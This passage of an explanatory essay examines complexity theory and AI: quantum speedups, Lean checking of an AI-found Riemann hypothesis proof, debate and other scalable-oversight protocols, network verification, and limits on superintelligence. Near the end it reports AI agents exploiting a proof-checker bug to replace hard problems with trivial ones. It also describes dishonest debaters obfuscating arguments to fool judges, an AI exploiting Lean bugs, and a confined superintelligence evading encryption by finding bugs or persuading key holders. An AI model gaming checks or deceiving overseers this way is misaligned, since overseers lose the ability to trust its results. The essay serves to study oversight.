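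The first argument is correct, since BQP lies within PSPACE, but it proves less than they want. A system could surpass people at every intellectual task without solving any uncomputable problem, and faster hardware could help it do so. Their other two arguments are stronger. They also saw superintelligence as an unsolved conceptual problem, but AI systems running on ordinary chips have since proved several of the theorems described here.

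Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, are more optimistic. They count at least seventy quantum algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than that of ordinary methods, consider many of them useful for AI, and expect more to be found. But slower growth can still be only a modest gain, as with Grover's algorithm.

Suppose a quantum computer performs a thousand steps a second and an ordinary processor performs a billion. Each would take about 17 minutes to search a trillion candidates. For 10^18 candidates, the quantum computer would need about 12 days and the ordinary processor about 32 years. But a million ordinary processors, far fewer than AI developers already have, would finish in about 17 minutes.

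Quantum computers would be more clearly useful for simulating molecules and materials, which could speed up research in chemistry. An AI system wouldn't have to run on quantum hardware to benefit. It could send simulations to a quantum computer and read the results, as a human chemist would.

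## Can a limited judge check the answers of a stronger solver?

A limited judge can often check a stronger solver's answers. For any problem in NP, a polynomial-time judge can check a "yes" answer if the solver supplies a short proof, however long the solver took to find it. A judge who asks random questions, or who sets two solvers against each other, can in theory check answers to every problem in PSPACE and more. But the stronger results assume ideal solvers, and real ones may fall well short.

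### Proofs that only machines have read

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the release contained only Lean source code and no paper. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the code's length as 17.4 million lines. Nobody has read all of it, which would take about 200 days at one line a second.

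Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed four tests for Lean proofs written by AI. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) describes in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* how the new proof met them.

1. The formal statement must be the right one. Alpöge used the version already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which Lean experts and number theorists had examined before.
2. All the code must compile. This takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, but dozens of people managed it and got identical proof files.
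3. The code must not contain a changed definition or an extra axiom. Volunteers restated the hypothesis in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.
4. Lean itself must be sound. Several independently written checkers therefore processed the whole proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes. One took just under 28 minutes and another just over three.

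The fourth test is necessary because Lean has had bugs. Aaronson mentions some that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could still exploit such weaknesses. He also observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had failed. The Lean community expressed "full confidence" in the proof in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Mathematicians still lack a complete explanation of the proof, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

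Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so the familiar rule that a − b + b = a is false for them. A person has to notice such mismatches. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and experts already knew it, but it is harder when an AI system writes many new definitions as well as the proof.

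A related problem is that an AI system may change a written proof's argument when translating it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the right answer is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot used the right factors without pointing out the error, so Lean confirmed the theorem, which is true, without checking the original argument. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where one estimate needs four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the Lean code. These mismatches don't cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, but people who want to learn from the paper or reuse its intermediate results still have to check it.

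### Random spot checks

A game of polynomial length may have no short proof of who wins, but IP = PSPACE means a polynomial-time judge can still check the result by asking a single untrusted solver random questions.

Suppose a solver claims that all four assignments satisfy x ∨ y, when only three do. The judge first turns the formula into the polynomial x + y − xy, which is 1 for assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 for the others. The solver is therefore claiming that the polynomial's values for the four assignments add up to 4.

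1. The judge asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, as a formula in x. The true answer is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. The solver needs a total of 4, so it must send something else, say 2x + 1.
2. The judge picks a random number for x, say 5. The solver's formula gives 11, so the solver must now defend the claim that the polynomial's values at (5, 0) and (5, 1) add up to 11. They really add up to 6.
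3. The solver sends a formula in y that gives the required total, say y + 5. The judge picks y = 7, for which this formula gives 12. The judge then works out the original polynomial at (5, 7), gets −23, and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the solver escapes only if the judge happens to pick that point. For 100 variables the judge needs 100 rounds, while counting directly would mean trying 2^100 assignments. If each formula has degree at most 10 and the judge picks from a billion values, a false claim survives with probability at most one in a million. (In practice the judge calculates with remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers small.)

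In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE by extending this method to quantified Boolean formulas. His proof treats "for all" as a product of two values instead of a sum, and uses extra rounds to keep the polynomials' degrees from growing too fast.

However, the method needs an explicit formula. A judge can evaluate x + y − xy at x = 5, but can't expect a person's opinion halfway between "yes" and "no" to fit a polynomial. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) model human judgement as a black box, and point out that IP = PSPACE is false in general for computations that can consult one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) retains a single solver for some of these computations. According to Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, that approach needs either a result that a few wrong judgements would not change or judgements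 with a suitable algebraic structure.

### Debate

Another way to use a black-box judge is to have two solvers compete. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue with each other about a question, with a human deciding which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

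To estimate how much a debate could achieve, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm. Consider the statement that there are values of x₁ and x₂ such that, for all values of y, the formula

(x₁ ∨ y) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬y)

is true. Alice defends the statement by choosing x₁ and x₂. Bob then chooses y, and the judge evaluates the formula once. If Alice makes x₁ true and x₂ false, Bob can make y true, which breaks the second clause. If Alice makes both true, Bob has no winning reply. So with perfect play, Alice wins exactly when the statement is true. If each player had 100 variables, there would be 2^200 combinations, but the judge would still evaluate only one.

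Each further round of debate adds another quantifier, "there is" or "for all". With a polynomial number of rounds, the debate becomes the game that determines whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, so optimal debaters let a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE.

Debate can also settle some questions by narrowing a disagreement. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half, and might claim 15 below 50 and 11 above. Bob disputes the upper half, which has only 10. Alice must then divide that range in the same way, and after a few more rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Each round halves the range, so 100 rounds are enough for 100-bit numbers.

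The judge does not need to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate about the output of a circuit known to the judge and both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's choice and three of Alice's values, which is about 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates.

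Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two AI systems competed to convince it. This is encouraging, but the debaters could not lie about the pixels they revealed, and in most arguments they could lie about the evidence.

### Asking about one cell at a time

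In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared several training proposals in the same way. He assumed that the human can run any polynomial-time algorithm and that the trained models are optimal, and asked which problems the human could rely on the model to solve.

| Proposal | What the model learns to do | Problems it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Copy a human's answers | P |
| Debate | Win arguments in front of a judge | PSPACE |
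| Amplification (weak HCH) | Copy a human who can consult the model | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | Please a human who can consult the model | EXP |
| Market making | Predict a human's conclusion after an adversary has argued | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Win debates in which each side can question earlier copies of the other | NEXP |
| Amplification (strong HCH) | As in weak HCH, but with pointers to texts of any length | Everything an algorithm can decide |

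These are lower bounds, so a proposal might reach more than the table shows.

HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is an imaginary tree of people. Each person receives a question, may pass smaller questions to others who can do the same, and answers using their replies. In weak HCH, every question and answer is a text of polynomial length. An optimal model gives the answers that the whole tree would give.

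Hubinger first proved that weak HCH reaches PSPACE and later improved this to EXP. To find out what a machine outputs after 2^100 steps, we ask the model about one cell in the last row of the machine's computation table. For any cell below the top row, the human asks about the three cells above it and applies the machine's rule. Nobody has to write more than a row number, a column number and the contents of a few cells.

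The same procedure evaluates a succinctly described circuit, with each human asking for the values that feed one gate. An optimal model would therefore solve Succinct Circuit Value, although each human does only a few minutes of work.

### Can real solvers play optimally?

Succinct Circuit Value has no polynomial-time algorithm, so no model that runs in polynomial time can be optimal in this sense. A commenter on Hubinger's post concluded more generally that the safety arguments for these proposals do not show that the models people build would be safe, because the arguments are about optimal models, which nobody can build. Hubinger broadly agreed, but replied that this only means finding guarantees that also hold for models that are not optimal.

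This objection seems right, especially for weak HCH. In the table example, the chain of questions is 2^100 levels deep. If the model got one answer in a million wrong, mistakes would almost certainly enter long before the last row, and there would be no opponent to point them out.

Other commenters doubted that a human is much like a polynomial-time algorithm. A person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P. One reply was that the theorems are still useful, much as a proof that a learning method converges under ideal conditions gives some confidence in a modified version. On this view, debate has the more convincing theorem, because real debaters could also narrow down a disagreement, while nobody expects people to simulate Turing machines. Irving and colleagues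 describe their complexity results only as analogies.

### Obfuscated arguments

In experiments with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate (*Debate update*).

Factoring provides an example. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, and suppose Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. Both debaters can run a fast test which shows that N is not prime, so Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. But he would have to factor N to find out which. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he chose into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. If N is as large as the numbers used in RSA, he has almost no chance of ending up at a factor.

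This doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem, since an optimal Bob would factor N. But the theorem doesn't specify how much computation an honest debater needs, and this example shows that when both debaters have limited computing power, the dishonest one can have the easier task.

### Debate between limited solvers

In the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater must run in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes out a complete argument in steps that a human could check. The other, Bob, goes through the same computation so he can find the first wrong step, and the judge consults human judgement only a fixed number of times. This avoids obfuscation, but the complete argument may be far too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can happen even if the AI system reached the answer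 in a few steps.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again lets Alice break her argument into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim for which she thinks his estimate is wrong and must say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't exploit the false subclaim because she can't locate it either.

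But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by assigning low probabilities. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the subclaims change a little. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's extra computation grows very fast with the number of subclaims. It includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10.

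Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the original theorem about this protocol. With Jonah Brown-Cohen, they then designed the simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In that protocol, Bob can either show that Alice's argument depends too heavily on a few subclaims, in which case she loses, or choose one subclaim at random to examine further.

Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 papers on a question support some conclusion, and claims that 66 do. If the conclusion lacks a majority, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one by checking a single claim at random. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol rules out arguments like this second one.

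If examining a paper leads to similar arguments about other papers, and so on for five levels, each attempt gives Bob at least a 1 in 4^5 (1,024) chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check. A few thousand repetitions will therefore almost certainly expose a lie, while checking everything would require examining 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, claims. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only as a black box can settle such an argument with substantially fewer judgements.

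This protocol improves on the earlier ones, but it still requires Alice to know the answers to her subclaims and to have a stable argument for her conclusion. A long mathematical proof is very unstable, because one false step invalidates it. The proof assistant Lean can check such a proof, but there is no equivalent tool for an argument that depends on human judgement at every step.

All these guarantees also assume that the judge answers the small final question correctly. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem for debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that weak judges can't reliably settle complex disputes between opponents, and proposes that the AI systems first resolve their disagreement or identify its crux. This makes the judge's task easier but removes some of the competition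 that is supposed to keep the systems honest.

### Checking the network itself

We could try to prove in advance that a network never gives a bad answer, instead of checking its answers one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that even simple versions of this problem are hard. For networks of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise, deciding whether some permitted input produces an output with a given property is NP-complete.

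We can see why by turning a 3-SAT formula into a network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. For each clause, let s be the sum of its literals' values, with ¬x counting as 1 − x. The network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), which is at most 1. For each variable x, it also computes the distance between x and 1/2, which is at most 1/2 and equals 1/2 only if x is 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of these numbers. For the earlier formula with three clauses and three variables, the output can reach 4.5 exactly when the formula has a solution.

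A safety check determines whether *no* input to a network produces a bad output. A single bad input is a short proof that the network is unsafe, but nobody knows how to give a short proof of safety for every safe network. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class coNP.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes this one of five "pillars of impossibility" for the safety of advanced AI. The coNP-completeness result holds for perfect safety in the worst case. Yao extends it to systems that may make a few errors, but the proof works only if the permitted error rate is below 2^−m, where m is the number of input bits. A practical requirement of one error in a billion is above that limit for any system with 30 or more input bits, although Yao argues that it is below the limit for complex systems. About three billion random tests without an error would show with 95% confidence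 that a system meets this requirement, provided that the tests resemble real use. Yao is right to worry that a capable system might seek out rare inputs or behave differently when tested, but this problem with testing does not follow from the theorem.

Yao's argument also relies on the claim that safe networks take up no volume in the space of possible weights, so training will never find one. But according to the proof, a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. A network with more than the required margin therefore stays safe under any small enough change, which means the safe networks around it do take up some volume. Yao's experiment also fits poorly with the claim, since 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold. Two other arguments, about training paths and about learning from finite data, depend on the zero-volume claim, so they fail too.

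Yao also calculates that only one in 2^(2^m) functions of m bits is safe, but this assumes that exactly one function is safe. If only one of the 32 possible five-bit inputs is dangerous, half of all functions are safe. A last theorem states that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats them all. A technique that replaces every policy with one that always refuses is a counterexample, although the technique would not be useful.

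Verifying an arbitrary network is still hard in the worst case, but developers don't have to verify arbitrary networks. They can choose designs that are easier to check, or require whoever builds a system to supply a proof that it is safe. A program like Lean could check even a very long proof. People would still have to write down what "safe" means, and unlike the Riemann hypothesis, safety has no agreed formal statement.

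## Do these limits cap a superintelligence?

Complexity limits apply to a superintelligence as much as to people, but no theorem shows that they would keep its abilities near the human level. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. Meeting that standard would not require solving every hard problem exactly.

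### The argument for a cap

The argument that complexity theory limits a superintelligence runs roughly as follows:

1. Many useful tasks, such as planning, design and drawing conclusions from evidence, contain problems that are NP-hard or harder.
2. No reasoner can solve large instances of these problems efficiently, however intelligent it is.
3. A more intelligent system can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than people can.
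4. Slightly larger instances bring only slightly larger benefits.
5. Designing a more intelligent system is itself one of these hard tasks, so self-improvement soon stalls.
6. AI systems will therefore not get far ahead of people.

The writer Ramez Naam made a version of this argument in two blog posts. In the first, he notes that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to N² for a problem of size N. Naam then argues that if designing a mind is also an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from the square root of 2, which is about 1.4, or 70% of 2.

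Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, makes a broader argument in Pebblebed's essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Adams argues that nobody can prove theorems about what a superintelligence could do, because "intelligence" has no technical definition, while "hardness" has one that covers every possible program. On this view, naturally occurring hard problems already constrain any AI system, and we could deliberately build stronger constraints, as cryptographers do. The essay opposes drastic restrictions on AI, and Pebblebed is an investment firm, so it may have a financial interest in the conclusion.

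Some people in online discussions of an intelligence explosion make the narrower claim that an AI system could improve itself only so far through software alone. They accept that a system able to design and build hardware could improve a lot, because hardware is still far from its physical limits. A system that could only rewrite its own code would have to find faster algorithms, and conjectures such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis seemed to limit how much faster those could be. The refutation of that hypothesis in October 2026 removed much of the support for this claim. It did not show that software can improve much further, since the new algorithms are useless for problems of any practical size.

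### From hard problems to real tasks

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers nearly all of them doubtful or false.

NP-hardness concerns the worst instances of a problem, which may seldom arise in useful tasks. Adams's examples (the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability and the knapsack problem) are poor illustrations of a limit on intelligence. Programs have found provably shortest tours of more than 80,000 points, SAT solvers handle some industrial formulas with millions of variables, and a fast algorithm can come within 1% of the best possible value for any knapsack problem.

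Gwern uses sorting to illustrate how much the inputs matter. Quicksort can take about n² steps, while merge sort never takes more than about n log n. For a million items, that is up to half a trillion comparisons against about 20 million. Programmers often choose Quicksort anyway because it is usually faster and the bad inputs are rare, but it is a poor choice if an opponent can pick the inputs. An algorithm can also beat the general lower bound of about n log n comparisons if it uses known facts about the data. If the items are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, it can count how often each number occurs, which takes time proportional to n.

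An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot that sees less well than a person can follow lines or barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. A theorem about the original problem then no longer limits the agent.

Complexity classes also leave out constant factors. A person and a machine may face the same growth in running time while the machine works a million times faster. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than the ones people got from evolution.

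Programs already play chess and Go better than any person, even though, as Gwern points out, both games are computationally hard. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold once argued that people who work on computationally hard mathematical problems would always have work, but AI systems have since proved famous conjectures in mathematics too.

### Does harder mean stalled?

In his second post, Naam uses a reader's spreadsheet in which a designer of intelligence 1 can create a system of intelligence 2, and higher levels are harder to reach. In a simple model of this kind, reaching level I takes I² units of work, and a designer of level I does 4I units per period. The levels go 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, never reaching 4.

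This ceiling depends on the assumption that every system starts from nothing. If each AI builds on the work already done, the levels go 1, 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and eventually rise by nearly 2 in each period, so intelligence keeps growing but doesn't explode. Gwern also notes that a system could at least copy itself, so its successor need not be less intelligent.

The model also holds computing power fixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips multiply "effective compute" by about 1.5 a year, higher spending by about 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by about 3, or roughly tenfold together. If each level takes twice as much work as the one before, tenfold annual growth would still add about 3.3 levels a year while it lasted. Spending cannot grow at that rate for ever, so this is only an argument against an early stall.

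Complexity theory does not establish which of these models is right. Nobody has shown that designing a better AI system is NP-hard, or that a level of intelligence corresponds to the size of a problem instance. Adams's complaint that "intelligence" is not a technical term therefore also counts against Naam's version of the cap.

The complaint that intelligence lacks a formal definition is somewhat overstated, since Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have proposed one. Under their definition, an agent's score is its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. The best possible agent, called AIXI, is uncomputable. Programs can approximate it, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in score. This fits with diminishing returns, but it applies to brute force, and researchers keep finding better methods.

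Animal brains show that adding neurons can have large consequences even with diminishing returns. Gwern compares a fly with about 250,000 neurons, a mouse with 71 million, a cat with 760 million and a person with 86 billion. It is hard to believe that a mouse is 284 times as intelligent as a fly, or a person 113 times as intelligent as a cat. Each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet people, unlike cats, have remade the planet. The comparison is loose, because neuron counts also depend on body size and nobody has a common scale of intelligence for these animals.

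Genewein and colleagues conclude that complexity limits "do hold exactly" but may be "quite vacuous" in practice. For example, a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess by searching the whole game tree, but existing programs play extremely well without searching it all. To rule out something useful, we would need a theorem about a problem that is hard and has no good approximation.

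Some such theorems exist. No fast algorithm can guarantee results much better than a random guess for certain systems of equations unless P = NP, and the Unique Games theorem covers a wide range of other problems. But these are also worst-case results.

Genewein and colleagues suspect that we often cannot know in advance how good an approximation will get. They give data compression as an example. Every file has a shortest program that prints it exactly, and any shorter program can at best print an imperfect copy. For one file, a program half that length might print an almost perfect copy, while for another it might print a useless one, and no general method can predict which will happen.

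### A thousand times more computing

Suppose a computer can perform a trillion steps in the time available, and then becomes a thousand times faster. The table shows how much larger a problem it can solve, ignoring constant factors.

| Running time | Largest n before | Largest n after |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2^√n | about 1,600 | about 2,500 |
| 1.33^n (the best deterministic bound for 3-SAT at practical sizes) | 96 | 121 |
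| 2^n (exhaustive search) | 39 | 49 |

For a task that takes n³ steps, a thousandfold gain in computing power multiplies the feasible size by 10. For exhaustive search, the same gain adds only about 10 variables, because 2^10 is about a thousand, and a trillionfold gain would add about 40. The argument that more computing power only makes slightly larger instances of hard problems solvable is therefore correct for exhaustive search.

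A better algorithm can do much more. Cutting the running time from 2^n to 1.33^n steps raises the feasible size from 39 to 96 variables on the original computer. Exhaustive search would need a computer about 80 quadrillion times faster to handle 96 variables.

The table also doesn't show how useful the larger solution is. Handling ten more variables could make a failed design work, or it could change nothing.

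### Rivals who face the same problem

In a contest, an agent needs only to do better than its opponent. Suppose two rivals search the 2^50 possible settings of 50 binary variables for a single solution, each in its own random order. One tests a billion settings a second and the other a trillion. Trying every setting would take the slower rival 13 days and the faster one 19 minutes. The faster rival could search only about ten more variables in the same time as the slower one, but on the same problem it finds the solution first about 1,999 times in 2,000.

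Even when nobody can find the perfect answer, a small advantage can decide who wins. Gwern gives the example of chess in 2016, when the program Komodo was rated 3,358 and Magnus Carlsen had peaked at 2,882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win about 99.8% of best-of-five matches. A shipping company that removed the last 1–2% of waste from its routes could also gain a lot on its rivals, because profit margins in the industry are only a few per cent.

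Small advantages can also multiply. If success in research depends on five factors multiplied together, improving each by 10% improves the result by 61%. An AI system may have other advantages that complexity theory does not cover. For example, its owner can copy it in minutes, while a human expert takes decades to train.

Greater speed helps little when the problem is far out of reach for both rivals. An attacker who tests 10^18 keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, and one a thousand times faster would still need 11 billion years. Someone with the key can decrypt the message almost immediately. A defender can therefore resist a much stronger attacker, as long as the defender chooses the problem and no shortcut exists.

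This is the most convincing part of Adams's argument, but the protection comes from one-way functions, not from NP-hardness, and nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Adams also writes that serious people are mostly not worried that strong AI will make cryptography useless. Given the weaknesses AI companies disclosed in December 2026, that confidence is easier to justify for symmetric ciphers than for public-key systems.

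An attacker can also avoid the hard problem. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency intercepted computers in the post and planted hardware in them, stole private keys, and exploited undisclosed software bugs. A superintelligence confined by encryption could likewise look for errors in the software or persuade someone to hand over the key.

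So whether hardness caps power depends on the goal. A company competing on quality only needs a better product than its competitor's, but a doctor trying to cure a disease needs a treatment that works, even if other doctors have done worse.

### Does self-improvement need exact solutions?

Training a neural network is NP-hard in the worst case, but developers have never needed the best possible weights, only a system better than the last one. Self-improvement would stall if the difficulty of finding further improvements grew faster than AI systems' ability to find them. Evidence from 2026 on this question is hard to interpret.

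One measure of progress is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Prediction is equivalent to compression, and Pachocki considers prediction the main source of a model's intelligence.

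Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

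Progress normally slows before it reaches a ceiling, so these figures are evidence against a ceiling close to the models of 2026. They do not show that AI caused the acceleration, and they come from one company and one kind of text. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used the larger computers that had become available in the meantime. On this account, the steep fall comes from catching up and may not last.

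Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn from rewards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

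Loss can also improve faster without a matching acceleration in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices, ECI and MCI, show no break in trend to match the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

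Capabilities did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that the rate of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Many people credited Anthropic's change to AI agents that help write code. But coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change, so Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If so, each company had a single jump from a new method, rather than AI repeatedly speeding up its own development.

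Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research but people remained involved. AI can contribute a lot to a new model without making the whole research process noticeably faster.

The October finding does not reveal a complexity ceiling either. If AI did 30% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be about 1.4 times as fast. If AI did 80%, it would be at most five times as fast. In both cases, the speed of the human work would limit progress, rather than the computational difficulty of a problem. We would learn more about a ceiling if AI systems did nearly all of the research and progress still slowed despite plenty of computing power and data.

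Partial automation is already having some effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. But these researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Self-improvement could also slow for reasons that have little to do with NP-hardness. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical growth in chip performance now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Developers might match that increase by running more copies of an AI researcher, if the copies are as good as human researchers.

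Testing may be a harder obstacle, because a system can improve itself reliably only if it can tell which changes are improvements. In one experiment, AI agents trying to prove difficult conjectures found a bug in the automated proof checker that let them replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they could not stop the others.

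### Computation, data and chaos

Someone who could predict markets, epidemics and wars years in advance would be extremely powerful. Exact inference is NP-hard, but a lack of good measurements would often limit a forecaster long before a lack of computing power did.

Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise by about 40. Precision has the same diminishing returns here as computing power has in exhaustive search. Once the computer is fast enough to run the weather model accurately, making it faster does not extend the forecast.

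Unlimited computing power would not remove the need for data. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations, but it still has to make those observations. If a million explanations are equally likely and each observation answers one yes-or-no question, it takes about 20 observations to find the right one, even if each answer rules out half of those that remain. Pretraining loss also has a minimum that more computing power can't lower, because some of what people write can't be predicted from the text before it. If the loss stopped falling, the cause could be this minimum rather than a lack of computing power.

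Data can also take the place of computation, as when AlphaFold learned from known protein structures instead of simulating how each protein folds. Where no such data exist, someone has to collect them, and that can take a fixed amount of time. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier measurement that predicts survival.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that a language model trained only on texts from before Newton could work out general relativity. The texts would lack calculus, the idea of universal gravitation, and the measurements needed to test a new theory. This is a thought experiment, and a superintelligence might get much more out of old data than people have. It would still need a way to choose between theories that fit the old data equally well.

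An agent that cannot predict something may still be able to control it. Gwern quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture by John von Neumann, who expected people to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A high enough flood barrier, for instance, protects a city even if no one can predict a month ahead which day the storm will come.
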